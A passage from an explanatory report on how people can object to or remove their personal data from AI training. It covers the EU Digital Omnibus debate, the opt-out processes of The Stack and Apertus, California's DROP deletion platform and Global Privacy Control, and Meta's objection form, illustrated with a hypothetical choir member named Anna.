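Companies also disliked the conditions attached to Article 88c. A position paper in the Estonian justice ministry's document register criticises the proposal for creating a "dual regime" in which AI has stricter and undefined conditions that differ from the rest of the GDPR. This is the neutrality argument again, used against the protections. A fair reply is that the GDPR already grants an unconditional right to object to advertising, where a late objection does less lasting harm. An advertiser can simply delete an address from its list, but, as the EDPB points out, developers cannot easily remove personal data from a trained model.

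Each side also claims that its position would help European business. noyb argues that the provision mainly benefits large American companies, since most European ones have less data and less capital. Aura Salla, one of the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. She also wants American companies to pay for European data, and has suggested raising this in trade talks with the United States.

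### Where Parliament stands

Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), shares responsibility for the proposal with Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists their committees, one for industry and one for civil liberties, as jointly responsible. Kaljurand said in the autumn that she would not compromise on data protection. Salla called for a real deregulation agenda and accused the Social Democrats and others of not wanting to change the GDPR at all.

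Kaljurand and Salla presented a first draft report on 13 July, according to Tar (2026) in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* reports that the draft would strengthen privacy protections and reverse some of the measures meant to simplify compliance. Other members then submitted more than 1,500 amendments, which Kaljurand and Salla were still working through in October.

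Parliament's target of February 2027 for its position now looks doubtful. In December, Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in a news item titled *Digital Omnibus* that negotiations had paused because the EPP, Parliament's largest group, was divided. Parliament can't begin negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission until it has a position. If it wants the law to include the unconditional objection or the browser signals, it will have to persuade governments that have already rejected both.

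## Removing opted-out data from two open corpora, The Stack and Apertus

A few developers have removed people's data on request without waiting for the EU to agree on a format. The research collaboration BigCode has accepted removal requests for The Stack, its corpus of source code, since 2022. It is led by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and the software company ServiceNow. The Swiss team that released the language model Apertus in September 2025 left out text from websites that refuse AI crawlers, even if crawlers had copied the text years before the refusal. Both projects document their data publicly, so outsiders can follow an opt-out from the request to the trained model, which commercial developers rarely make possible.

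### Opting out of The Stack

The Stack consists of files from public repositories on GitHub, where most open-source programmers keep their code. For the first versions, BigCode included only code with permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions. Many programmers had chosen these licences before anyone trained language models on code, so BigCode also let them have their code removed from the dataset.

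To opt out, programmers at first filled in a form with their GitHub username and the email address linked to their code, according to *The Stack* (2022). In November 2022 BigCode launched a web tool, "Am I in The Stack?", which lists the repositories in the corpus that belong to a username. The tool also creates a link for sending a removal request through GitHub in two clicks, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023). The request has a fixed title and a list of items, according to the template in lvwerra's *Update app.py*, a change to the tool's code. Programmers can ask BigCode to remove everything, or only certain repositories, discussions or commits (saved changes to the code).

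This message is much simpler than Anna's DPV file, and BigCode's software can act on it. GitHub requires a login, and every file in the corpus is labeled with the name of its repository, so the software can check that the sender owns the code and then find it. BigCode also stores approved requests to keep the code out of later versions. Anna can't count on a login to verify her request or a recorded source to locate her data.

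Only a repository's owner can opt out. In July 2026 a contributor to NixOS, an open-source operating system, asked on the project's forum for someone with enough authority to withdraw its repositories. Others in the discussion, *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, replied that the project's licence permits this use and that models trained on the code would be better at helping NixOS users. One participant put the question on the agenda of the project's steering committee. Anna would be in a similar position if the choir kept its newsletters in a GitHub repository. She could email BigCode about personal data she found in the corpus, but someone would have to read the email and decide what to do.

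BigCode's automatic redaction might help her more. For StarCoder, the main model it trained on The Stack, BigCode used a detection model to replace names, email addresses, passwords and similar details with placeholders. It paid 1,399 people in 35 countries to mark personal data in 12,000 samples of code, and trained the detector on their labels. The detector scored 90% on F1, a measure that combines how much of the personal data it finds with how much of what it flags is personal data. Redaction protects people who have never heard of the corpus, though it misses some details and leaves the rest of the sentence in place.

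### How much each release removed

By the first cut-off, BigCode had received nine requests covering 299 repositories. According to *SantaCoder* (2023), the report on BigCode's first model, 161 of these were not in the corpus because they had no permissive licence. BigCode removed the other 138. By the time it prepared the data for StarCoder, 44 people had opted out.

BigCode announced on X that it would train StarCoder2 and gave developers until 20 November 2023 to object. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that BigCode then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. The Stack v2 drew on 104.2 million repositories, so BigCode removed about 15 in every million.

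| Release | Latest opt-outs it reflects | Reported removals | Model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.1 | 15 November 2022 | 138 repositories | SantaCoder |
| v1.2 | 9 February 2023 | repositories of 44 people | StarCoder |
| v2.0.1 | 20 October 2023 | 1,561 repositories | StarCoder2 |
| v2.1.0 | 9 April 2024 | no figure | none by BigCode |
| v1.3 | 29 July 2026 | no figure | none by BigCode |

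All three models were therefore trained on data that excluded the repositories people had withdrawn by the cut-off, but the sources disagree about some of the cut-off dates. The dates in the table come from the datasets' pages. For v2.0.1, BigCode's *The Stack v2* gives a date one month earlier than the paper. For v1.1, the page's date is two weeks later than the one in the model's report. A programmer who asked for removal in early November 2023 can't tell from these documents whether the request was in time.

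Few people opted out of The Stack, but this is weak evidence that programmers approved, because most GitHub users probably never heard of it. In early 2023 members of BigCode consulted 50 people, mostly in North America and Europe, and none wanted to withdraw their code. But BigCode found them through research organisations and workshops on data rights, where people already knew about The Stack or were about to hear of it. Some of those who opted out wanted BigCode to ask first or thought it unfair to use their code without payment. Others considered their code too poor to learn from or had left personal information in it.

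A removal also covers only the named repository. Programmers copy permissively licensed code into their own projects, and *StarCoder* (2023) lists these copies as a limitation of the removal process. If several repositories contained an identical file, the first version of the corpus attributed it only to the one that came first alphabetically, so a person could withdraw a repository and leave the same file in the corpus under someone else's name.

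The full corpus of version 3, which Hugging Face released in July 2026, makes it possible to find such copies. It lists every repository that contains each distinct file and gives each file a number that links it to near-identical ones. A maintainer could use this index to delete a file about Anna wherever it occurred, but Hugging Face would have to accept requests about a file's contents from people who own none of the repositories.

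### What BigCode asked of people with older versions

Removing a repository from the next release does not remove it from copies people already have, and by May 2023 people had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times. BigCode's terms of use therefore require users to update their copy to the most recent usable version. Users have to agree to this and share their email address and username to get access. According to Hugging Face's *The Stack dedup*, the page for a version without near-duplicates, the maintainers will email users when the most recent usable version changes. Anyone who passes the corpus on has to impose the same terms.

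This arrangement was unusually thorough for a free dataset, but it relies on users' cooperation, because a downloaded copy keeps working after a new release appears. The terms also don't address models. A user on Hugging Face asked whether developers had to retrain a model from scratch whenever a new version came out (kiyono, in *Queries for the latest usable version*), and the question seems to have gone unanswered.

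In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint on Hugging Face about the same gap, a programmer called arborelia wrote that BigCode had removed the code from v2.1 but that Hugging Face still distributed v2.0.1, and that BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on the older version. BigCode released StarCoder2 before the cut-off for v2.1, so it could not have trained the model on that version. But it could have stopped offering the older data, which its own terms required other people to replace.

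Other developers also train models on data filtered with old opt-out lists. *EngGPT2* (2026), a March report on a language model, describes training on StarCoderData, the cleaned dataset behind StarCoder. That dataset reflects opt-outs only up to 9 February 2023, so it still included data from anyone who objected in the following three years. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), published in June, used v2.1.0, whose opt-out list ends in April 2024. The two teams did not necessarily ignore removals they knew about, since the maintainers still offered the data they used.

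### What became of the scheme

BigCode planned to update The Stack every three months. It said that if it could no longer maintain the corpus, it would stop distributing it in that form and restrict its use, including for training new models. But almost three and a half years passed between the cut-offs for v1.2 and v1.3, and the corpus apparently stayed online throughout.

Opt-out requests continued to arrive in the meantime. A critic in a Hugging Face discussion titled *Opt-out form* counted more than 1,700 on GitHub and wrote that BigCode did not appear to have acted on the earliest ones. This is one person's count, but a backlog would be expected because BigCode removes code only when it publishes a new release.

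The opt-out scheme then resumed. According to Hugging Face's *The Stack*, v1.3 removes every repository whose owner opted out before 29 July 2026, and all repositories of users and organisations no longer on GitHub. The second rule helps people who deleted their accounts without sending an opt-out request.

Version 3 of The Stack keeps the checking tool and the opt-out. Hugging Face applied the opt-out requests before the first release and promises to remove further repositories before each patch release. It also redacts personal details in the training version. Hugging Face's page for the full corpus, *The Stack v3*, warns that this larger version is unredacted and may contain emails, passwords and other personal data.

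Version 3 gives its maintainers less control over copies. Version 2 contained only file identifiers, and users had to fetch the files from the Software Heritage archive, so a deletion there could take effect for everyone who had not yet downloaded the file. Version 3 includes the files themselves, and its documentation doesn't repeat the duty to update older copies. One user has already uploaded a copy under another account, with the official documentation.

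Other corpus builders have also started to reuse version 3. *UltraData-Code* (2026), published in October, describes a new corpus that starts from version 3's training files and keeps those most relevant to programming tasks, including 24.7 million of 97 million Python files. If a programmer opts out of The Stack now, the next patch release will leave out their code, but the new corpus will change only if its builders repeat their selection.

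### Applying new refusals to old crawls

The Apertus team had no opt-out requests to work from. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed the model with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. Much of its training text came from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, which contain pages that Common Crawl had collected since 2013. Few websites refused AI crawlers in those years, so the old crawls could not show which sites would refuse today.

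*Apertus* (2025) describes how the team applied current opt-outs to pages crawled earlier. The team ranked web domains by how much text they contributed and selected the top million for English and the top million for other languages. It checked each domain's robots.txt, as of January 2025, against a list of well-known AI crawlers. Where the file blocked them, the team deleted the blocked pages from every year of the collection. It kept the text of sites with no accessible robots.txt.

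The filter removed about 8% of the tokens (the word fragments a model processes) in the English text and 4% of those in other languages. English-language sites probably opt out more often because many belong to large publishers, although who sets the rules also varies between countries and platforms.

This goes further than the IETF's draft, under which a crawler applies the preference in force when it fetches a page. If the choir forum had barred AI crawlers in December 2024, the Apertus team would have deleted the 2019 thread even though Common Crawl copied it lawfully years earlier. But this would have happened only if the forum was among the top million domains, and a site for amateur singers might well not be. A refusal added in February 2025 would have come too late for the first model. Swiss AI's (2026) summary of the training data for Apertus 1.5, published in August, again lists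 filtering for robots.txt and personal information.

### What the missing text cost

Developers often argue that models need all the text they can get. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested this by measuring the data compliance gap, the difference in performance between a model trained on everything and one trained without the sites that opted out. They used models with 1.5 billion parameters, small by current standards. In one experiment, they trained models from scratch on each version of the data. In another, they continued training a compliant model with the opted-out text, as a developer might do after buying a licence.

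The performance gap was close to 0% for general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers reduced performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. This may be because many websites state the same common facts, while a few publishers hold most of the detailed medical literature.

Three of the paper's seven authors also lead the Apertus project, so they have a stake in the result. A much larger model might benefit more from the removed text. The result also reflects refusals as of January 2025, before Shoptet and others added theirs. Still, it weakens one argument a developer might use against Anna. A developer that can delete 8% of its English text with almost no loss of general knowledge can hardly claim compelling grounds for keeping one post about a choir.

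Opting out can do more for people whose details are rarely repeated on the web. Deleting one site from a corpus does little for a politician whose details appear on thousands of others, but Anna's epilepsy appears in a single thread, as far as she knows, so deleting that thread could keep it out of the model entirely.

### A filter for released weights

Once the Apertus team had released the weights, it could no longer delete anything from other people's copies, so it planned to give users a way to filter the model's output. The model's use policy, quoted in a thread called *Apertus* on the Open Source Initiative's forum, promises "a file with hash values" for this purpose. Hash values are fingerprints like the one Anna could have put in her DPV message. The file is supposed to reflect the deletion requests that SNAI, the Swiss National AI Institute, receives, and the policy advises users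 to download it again every six months.

The quoted passage does not specify how the filter works, but it would have to work roughly as follows. SNAI receives a request, chooses a piece of text to suppress and adds its fingerprint to the file. The user's software calculates fingerprints of the words and phrases in each answer, compares them with the file and blocks any match. This way, SNAI never has to publish a readable list of people who have complained.

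What the filter blocks depends on which text SNAI fingerprints. If SNAI fingerprints "Anna Berg", the filter would block the name for everyone who has it. If it fingerprints the whole sentence about her epilepsy, the filter would miss the same information in other words. Names are also easy to guess, so an employer could calculate the fingerprint of "Anna Berg" and check whether it is in the file. SNAI could prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation, but every user of the filter would need the key.

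No filter file seems to be public 15 months after the model's release. SNAI may not have accepted any deletion requests yet, or it may be distributing the file less visibly. The summary for Apertus 1.5 does give an email address for such requests.

Even a good filter would not suit every use of the model. The Swiss canton of Ticino runs Apertus on its own systems to translate official documents, as EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes. If the canton applied a filter containing Anna's name, a translated letter about her would leave out her name. The canton could reasonably skip the filter or use it only where the model answers questions.

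The Apertus policy "strongly" advises users to apply the filter but leaves the choice to them, describing them as independent controllers of any personal data they process with the model. BigCode, by contrast, required people to update their copies of The Stack.

### The duty to pass on an erasure

Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller that erases personal data to notify the recipients of that data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If Anna asks, the controller must also tell her who the recipients are. Article 19 does not cover objections, so Anna first has to obtain erasure, which Article 17(1)(c) entitles her to after a successful objection.

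If a controller has made the data public and has to erase it, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers processing the data that Anna has asked them to erase any links to it or copies of it. What is reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. This duty overlaps with the one in Article 19, which is easier to apply to recipients the controller can name, but Article 17(2) also covers organisations that found the data by themselves.

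A restriction under Article 18 works faster. Article 19 covers restrictions too, so the controller should notify the recipients while it is still assessing Anna's objection. A corpus builder could receive that notice in time to leave the post out of its next release.

Both duties require only a message to developers. A developer that receives it must still decide whether Anna's request is valid against its own use of the data, and might claim grounds that the corpus builder did not have. Article 17's exception for scientific research applies only where erasure would seriously impair the research. BigCode and the Apertus team are both research projects, but they would struggle to use this exception to refuse to erase a single post, because they removed so little data or lost so little by removing it.

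Which law applies also depends on where the controller is. EPFL's *Apertus* announcement mentions Swiss data protection law, and the GDPR applies to a Swiss institution only in certain cases, for example if it offers a service to people in the EU.

BigCode's terms for the first two versions of The Stack would make Article 19 fairly easy to follow. The maintainers have an email address for everyone who accepted the terms, so they could notify them all with one message. It could tell users to download the new release without naming anyone. The law is less clear on kiyono's question about existing models. If a developer deletes the post from its corpus but leaves the weights unchanged, it would be notifying the people who downloaded the model of an erasure that did not affect their copies.

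### Copies that are already elsewhere

Common Crawl is in a harder position than BigCode because it does not know who has its data. It publishes each crawl as a separate archive, and the one for August 2026 contains about 85 tebibytes of saved pages in 100,000 files. Common Crawl (2026) explains that anyone can download the files by adding a standard prefix to the listed file names. A developer can therefore have a complete copy without an account or a contract.

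If the choir forum blocks Common Crawl's crawler, the earlier archives remain unchanged. In November 2025 the American magazine *The Atlantic* reported that Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing their articles, but that its archive files showed no sign of changes since 2016. Even if Common Crawl did delete the thread from every archive, it would have no list of recipients to notify. Article 17(2) might then require something like a public notice of withdrawn pages. The notice would have to contain fingerprints of the addresses, because a plain list would lead readers to the pages people wanted forgotten.

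Common Crawl publishes the robots.txt files it captured along with each archive. A corpus builder can use them to check what a site refused at the time of the crawl. To find later refusals, the builder has to fetch the current files, as the Apertus team did.

Software Heritage, which supplied the code for the second version of The Stack, handles removals more openly. Its staff review requests based on copyright or data protection and delete the data from the main archive if they find the request legitimate. Other organisations keep complete copies, called mirrors, and Software Heritage's *Takedown notices on mirrors* explains that deletions are not applied to these automatically. Each mirror is subject to its own country's law, so its operator has to review the removal and may receive separate requests. Software Heritage at least knows its mirrors and can inform them, as Article 19 assumes.

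Spawning, the company behind ai.txt, tried to avoid the problem of old copies with its Do Not Train registry. Creators could search for their work in LAION-5B, a dataset of billions of image links with captions, and register the items they wanted to exclude from training. Developers could then check the registry before downloading images. This works better for LAION-5B than it would for Common Crawl, because LAION-5B doesn't store the images. Each developer has to download them, so a refusal registered years after the dataset's release can still take effect.

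The registry reached about 80 million opt-outs, according to *Consent by Design*, a Hugging Face post. Most came through partnerships with platforms, and only about 40,000 came from individual artists. As with Shoptet's robots.txt files, the total therefore mainly reflects decisions by companies. Developers could choose whether to consult the registry, and those who had already downloaded the images had no need to. The registry was designed for creators, so Anna could not have used it for the thread. But a similar list of objections to personal data could work the same way if developers had to check it before each new training run.

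## One deletion request to many companies in California

Since 1 August 2026, California has required data brokers to download deletion requests from a state website and compare them with their records. A data broker is a business that knowingly collects and sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) built the website, called the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), under the state's Delete Act of 2023. A resident submits one request, and more than 650 registered companies must collect it, including those she has never heard of.

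Like the crawl operator in Anna's story, data brokers hold data about people who don't know the brokers exist. DROP is probably the best available test of whether a law can deliver one person's request to every company holding her data. Only Californians can use it, so suppose Anna has moved to Sacramento.

### One form and one identity check

Anna first has to show that she lives in California. The California Identity Gateway, a separate state system, checks this, and DROP stores only the result. According to CalPrivacy's *How DROP works*, the relevant facts include which state issued her driving licence and where she is registered to vote.

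She then enters her names, date of birth, ZIP code, email address and phone number. She can add identifiers for her phone, television and car, because some brokers collect data by device. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) explains that a first and last name may not be enough for a broker to find the right record.

The form may also ask her to verify her email address and phone number. This is more useful than the identity card a model developer might demand, because a broker may file its record of her under the email address she has just verified. Brokers are not allowed to contact her to verify the request again, so one check is enough for all of them.

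An authorised agent (a person or company acting on a consumer's behalf) can help with the form, but only after the consumer has passed the residency check. A privacy organisation therefore couldn't submit requests in bulk unless each person had passed the check first.

### How brokers find a match

CalPrivacy's *Text of Regulations*, in force since 1 January 2026, requires each broker to select the lists that match the identifiers in its records. One list contains email addresses, another phone numbers, and another combinations of name, date of birth and ZIP code. A broker that has email addresses for some people and only phone numbers for others must use both lists. Brokers must download new requests at least every 45 days.

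The lists contain hashes, the fingerprints that a single stray comma can spoil. The regulations avoid that problem by prescribing how brokers prepare their data. They must use lowercase letters, remove spaces and punctuation except in email addresses, and replace accented letters, so that Björn O'Connor-López becomes `bjornoconnorlopez`. Anna's details, with an invented date of birth, would change like this:

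```
First name      Anna            anna
Last name       Berg            berg
Date of birth   14 March 1988   19880314
ZIP code        95814-1234      95814
```

The broker hashes the four items separately, joins the four codes and hashes the result. If it has an old ZIP code for Anna, the final code is completely different and the comparison fails, although the broker might still find her by email address.

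CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) slightly overstates the protection when it describes hashing as a form of encryption that keeps raw data away from brokers. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and the list specifies the hashing algorithm. If the algorithm is fast, a broker could hash every possible number within minutes and recover every phone number on the list. Privacy therefore also depends on a rule that brokers may use the lists only to comply with the Delete Act.

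When a broker finds a match, it has 45 days to delete all data associated with the identifier, including inferences about the person. It may keep data that the person gave it directly as a customer and data that the law exempts. If several people share the identifier, such as a family phone number, the broker cannot tell whose data to delete and must stop selling the data of all of them. If it finds no match, it keeps the list and checks newly collected data against it before selling any, so Anna's request also covers data that the broker acquires later.

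At its next download, the broker reports one of four results for each request: "record deleted", "record exempted", "record opted out of sale" or "record not found". Anna can look up the results, which may take 90 days to appear. The codes are much less informative than DPV's justifications, but every broker has to use the same four, so the agency can count the results.

### Contractors and buyers

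A broker must also direct its service providers and contractors to delete the data. The regulations do not require it to do the same with companies that have already bought the data. A buyer that is itself a broker will download Anna's request from DROP, but any other buyer can keep its copy without learning of the request. The text of Article 19 of the GDPR is stronger because it covers every recipient, but it leaves each controller to identify them.

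Some of those buyers develop AI. Since 2026, brokers have had to disclose when they register whether they have shared data with developers of generative AI systems. More than 30 have reported doing so, according to Stanford (2026). It is unclear how much this data contributes to AI models because developers disclose little about how they build them. If one of these brokers sold Anna's record to a developer in June, her request would delete the broker's copy but not the developer's.

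### Results and penalties

More than 600,000 Californians now use DROP, and brokers have deleted data an average of more than 200 times per user, according to Smalley (2026), in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*. In early October, CalPrivacy reported that at least one broker had deleted data for 99% of users, and 100 or more brokers had done so for 70%. It described these as results from the first three months of processing, although only about two months had passed.

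Californians made little use of their deletion rights with brokers before they could send one request to many of them. Nearly 150 of about 570 registered brokers reported that they had not received any deletion requests from Californians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*. A state privacy law passed in 2018 already let people send such requests, but they had to find each broker first. Publicity may explain part of the change, but 600,000 people would probably not have written to 650 companies each.

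Brokers report their own deletion figures. Independent audits will begin in 2028 and take place every three years. Until then, outsiders have little way to check an answer of "record not found", which a broker might give wrongly but in good faith if it prepared its data carelessly.

A broker can be fined $200 a day for failing to register and $200 per request per day for ignoring deletion requests, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. In theory, ignoring 600,000 requests could bring fines of up to $120 million a day. Actual fines have been far smaller. A broker in Virginia agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late and promised to honour DROP requests, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. The agency also fined Datamasters, which had sold lists of people with particular illnesses without registering, according to Mondaq's *Is Your Business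 a Data Broker?*

The latest decision on CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* page is from August 2026, before the first 45 days of processing were over. The list therefore can't show how the agency will treat a broker that registers on time and then ignores deletion requests.

The agency also polices the register, since DROP covers only the companies in it. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns of a $200 fine for each day that an incorrect entry remains, even if the mistake was unintentional. A false answer about sales to AI developers would count as an incorrect entry. Under CalPrivacy's August draft, *Text of Proposed Regulations* (2026), a broker that corrected a faulty registration would count as registered only from the date of the correction.

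### Global Privacy Control

Californians can also tell businesses not to sell their data or share it for targeted advertising across different websites. Global Privacy Control (GPC) lets a browser send this request automatically, by adding one line to each request for a page:

```
Sec-GPC: 1
```

The line does not identify a person or give a reason. It is technically similar to Do Not Track, which most websites ignored, but California law specifies what the recipient must do. Under the rules reproduced in CalPrivacy's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a business that sells or shares data must treat such a signal as a valid opt-out for the browser and any profile linked to it. If Anna is logged in, the opt-out also covers her account and any offline sales. The business cannot require more information from her before it complies.

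Companies have paid settlements in cases that involved ignoring the Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal, among other violations. Tractor Supply, a chain of farm shops, settled for $1.35 million, and PlayOn Sports, which streams school sport, settled for $1.1 million. *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights* (Anderson and McCulloh, 2026) lists both settlements, along with the Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025, which will require browser developers to offer GPC from 1 January 2027. Draft rules that CalPrivacy (2026) announced on 4 December would name GPC explicitly and require businesses to honour a signal before they deploy tracking technology to sell or share data. The agency is taking comments until 20 January 2027.

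The main limitation of GPC, like that of the European browser signal ADPC, is that it goes only to websites that Anna visits. Its effect can be narrow even there. In the agency's example, a man called Caleb visits a shop's website without logging in. The shop has to stop selling the data linked to his browser but can't apply the opt-out to his account, because it doesn't know that the browser and the account belong to the same person. The signal also covers only the selling and sharing of data, so a company that trained its own model on Anna's data would not necessarily breach it.

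### The Data Rights Protocol

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit organisation that tests products, developed the Data Rights Protocol for requests that must name the person and get an answer. The organisation's app, Permission Slip, acts as people's authorised agent under California law. The protocol lets an agent's software submit a request, check its status or withdraw it, and lets the company's software answer. Without a protocol, the agent has to send emails or fill in each company's form.

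A request specifies a right, such as deletion, access or opting out of sale, and includes details to help the company find the person. The agent signs each message cryptographically, which proves which agent sent it, but the company still has to trust that the agent has checked the person's identity. OneTrust and Transcend, which sell privacy software to businesses, helped develop the protocol. A supplier that builds the protocol into its software can make it available to many client companies at once.

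Unlike DROP, the protocol can reach companies that aren't brokers, but no law requires them to join. Anderson and McCulloh summarise more than 40 written comments on the agency's plans, which included complaints about the friction agents face. The commenters disagreed about how businesses should receive and verify agents' requests. Anna would also need a new type of request, because the protocol covers the rights in California's law and not an objection to AI training under the GDPR.

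### Whether a model developer is a data broker

DROP would help Anna with AI only if the companies that hold the choir thread had to use it. A developer that scrapes the thread collects data about someone it has no relationship with, which meets half of the definition of a data broker. Even if she had an account with the developer, it could still be a broker, because the regulations treat a company as a broker for any data it sells that it collected elsewhere.

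The other half of the definition, selling personal information, is harder to prove. A developer that charges for a chatbot mainly sells a service. If the chatbot told a paying employer about Anna's epilepsy, her lawyer could argue that the developer had sold the information, especially because California law recognises that AI systems can contain personal information. The agency does not appear to have decided such a case. Hall and Gorinstein, two lawyers who advise companies on these rules, think broker status is far from straightforward when the data comes from publicly available databases.

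A company that licensed scraped text to developers for money would fit the definition better. Common Crawl fits it worst, because it is a non-profit organisation that gives its archives away and the Delete Act applies to businesses that sell data. It would therefore probably have no duty to download the list, even though most other copies come from its copy.

California's ordinary right to deletion, which people exercise by writing to each business, will soon cover more data. A business can now keep information that it got from someone other than the person making the request. A law signed in September ends this exception on 1 January 2027, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). A developer will no longer be able to refuse just because it got the post from a crawl, but Anna will have to find out which developers to write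 to.

### Publicly available information

A developer could still argue that the post is not personal information, because California's privacy law excludes publicly available information from the definition. CalPrivacy gives the example of public records, but the exclusion also covers information that a business reasonably believes the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the general public. It includes information made available by someone the person shared it with, unless she restricted it to a specific audience.

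This last provision could defeat Anna's request. She presumably told someone in the choir about her epilepsy, and few people specify that a remark is only for a certain audience. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the post remains personal data no matter how many people can read it.

The law still covers some of the data in a training corpus despite the exclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their training data may include personal information as California defines it, according to PYMNTS. But because of the exclusion, a developer and Anna could agree on what the post says, who wrote it and whom it is about, and still disagree on whether she has a right to have it deleted.

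### Anna's email address and the choir thread

Suppose that California removed the exclusion and required everyone who builds or sells a training corpus to download the DROP lists. A corpus has no column for email addresses, so the builder would run a program to find every piece of text that looks like one, hash each address and compare it with the list. The results would depend on where Anna appears:

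| What the company holds | What matches | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A broker's record with her email address and the medicines she buys | The address | The broker deletes the record |
| A concert page that gives her email address for tickets | The address | The builder finds the page but must decide how much to delete |
| The choir thread, with her name, her town and her epilepsy | Nothing | The builder reports "record not found" |

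Everything filed under Anna's email address in the broker's database is about her, but nothing on the concert page marks where the information about her begins or ends. Deleting only the address from the page would leave her name, while deleting the whole page would also remove the soloists and the programme.

The thread contains no email address or phone number. Her name supplies two of the four items in the combined identifier, and the town might suggest a ZIP code, but her date of birth is missing. The builder could therefore follow every rule, truthfully report no match, and keep the sentence about her epilepsy.

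Privacy filters can make this worse. Replacing email addresses with placeholders, as BigCode did for StarCoder, protects people from unwanted messages but also removes the detail DROP could have used to find them. If the thread had contained Anna's address, DROP would find no match in a filtered copy, which would still disclose her illness.

Matching text against a list of hashed names would find the thread, along with passages about every other Anna Berg. A corpus builder could adapt DROP's rule for shared identifiers, which requires a broker to stop selling the data of everyone who matches, and leave every passage that contains the name out of training. Anna would not have to send anyone the thread's address or a quotation about her health. This would remove little text if few people shared her name, but a large amount of political reporting if she had the same name as a head of government.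 The builder would also need a rule for nicknames, misspellings and posts that call her only "our alto from Sacramento".

Extending DROP to AI developers by law would be fairly simple. California would have to define which companies must collect the requests, require those companies to register and fine any that don't take part, as it has done with data brokers. The form would need more work. It collects the details companies use to look people up, but the choir thread can be found only by its text or where it was published.

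## The objection forms of Meta and OpenAI

Europe has no counterpart to DROP, so Anna has to send her objection to each developer separately. Meta and OpenAI both have online forms for this. Most people who send Meta an objection have a Facebook or Instagram account, so the company knows whose posts to leave out. OpenAI usually has to identify people from the details they send.

### Meta's pause and restart

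In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, that it wanted to train its language model on what European adults post publicly. In June it told users that training would start on the 26th. The DPC raised concerns, noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, and Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, sent Meta a formal warning. Meta postponed the plan. It went ahead in the UK that September and offered users an objection form, according to Which?'s *Facebook and Instagram plans to use UK posts to train AI models*.

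In the EU, the DPC first asked the EDPB for an opinion. In that opinion, adopted in December 2024, the board accepted that legitimate interests could be a legal basis for training AI models. Meta revised its plan and agreed with the DPC on safeguards, including an objection form and the removal of some identifying details from the training data.

In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans*, Meta (2025) justified the training as a way to teach its models European dialects, humour and local knowledge. It added that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. The training began on 27 May 2025 and covers adults' public posts, comments and photos, including old ones, and their conversations with Meta's chatbot. Meta excludes private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI.

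### What an accepted objection covers

To object, a user logs in, opens the form and submits it, which takes about a minute. Users can leave the box for reasons empty. Meta has said that it accepts every objection, with or without reasons, according to Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026). Meta therefore already offers these users something close to the unconditional objection that the Council dropped from the GDPR reform.

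HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a Q&A from Hamburg's data protection authority, explains how Meta handles objections. Meta confirms each objection in the app or by email. One objection covers all accounts linked in Meta's Accounts Centre, but people must object separately for each unlinked account. Objections from 2024 still count if Meta confirmed them at the time.

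The objection covers much less than all of Meta's data about the person:

| Data | Does the objection cover it? |
|---|---|
| The person's own public posts | Yes, in future training |
| Own posts that Meta has already trained on | No, the model stays as it is |
| Posts about the person on someone else's account | Only if the account holder objects |
| Posts on the pages of schools, clubs and companies | No, and these pages cannot object |
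| The person's conversations with Meta's chatbot | No |
| Web pages and data licensed from other companies | No, there is a separate form |

Suppose the choir also has a public Facebook page where someone mentioned Anna's epilepsy. Even if Anna objected through her own account and got a confirmation within minutes, Meta could still train on the post. She would have to ask the choir to delete it. Tobias Judin, who heads the international section of Norway's data protection authority, told Digi.no that people can hardly ever be sure Meta isn't training on their data, even if they object and delete their accounts.

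The original thread is on the choir forum, so Anna would need Meta's separate form for web data. People without an account can use it, but HmbBfDI notes that Meta asks them for more detailed information and supporting documents. Because Meta can't use an account to identify Anna's data, it treats her much as OpenAI does.

### The Cologne ruling

Verbraucherzentrale NRW sought an injunction to stop Meta's AI training. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May 2025, four days before the training began. The full ruling, available from Verbraucherzentrale NRW, is one of the most detailed European decisions on objections to AI training. However, it is preliminary, because in urgent proceedings Meta only had to show that its version of the facts was more likely than not.

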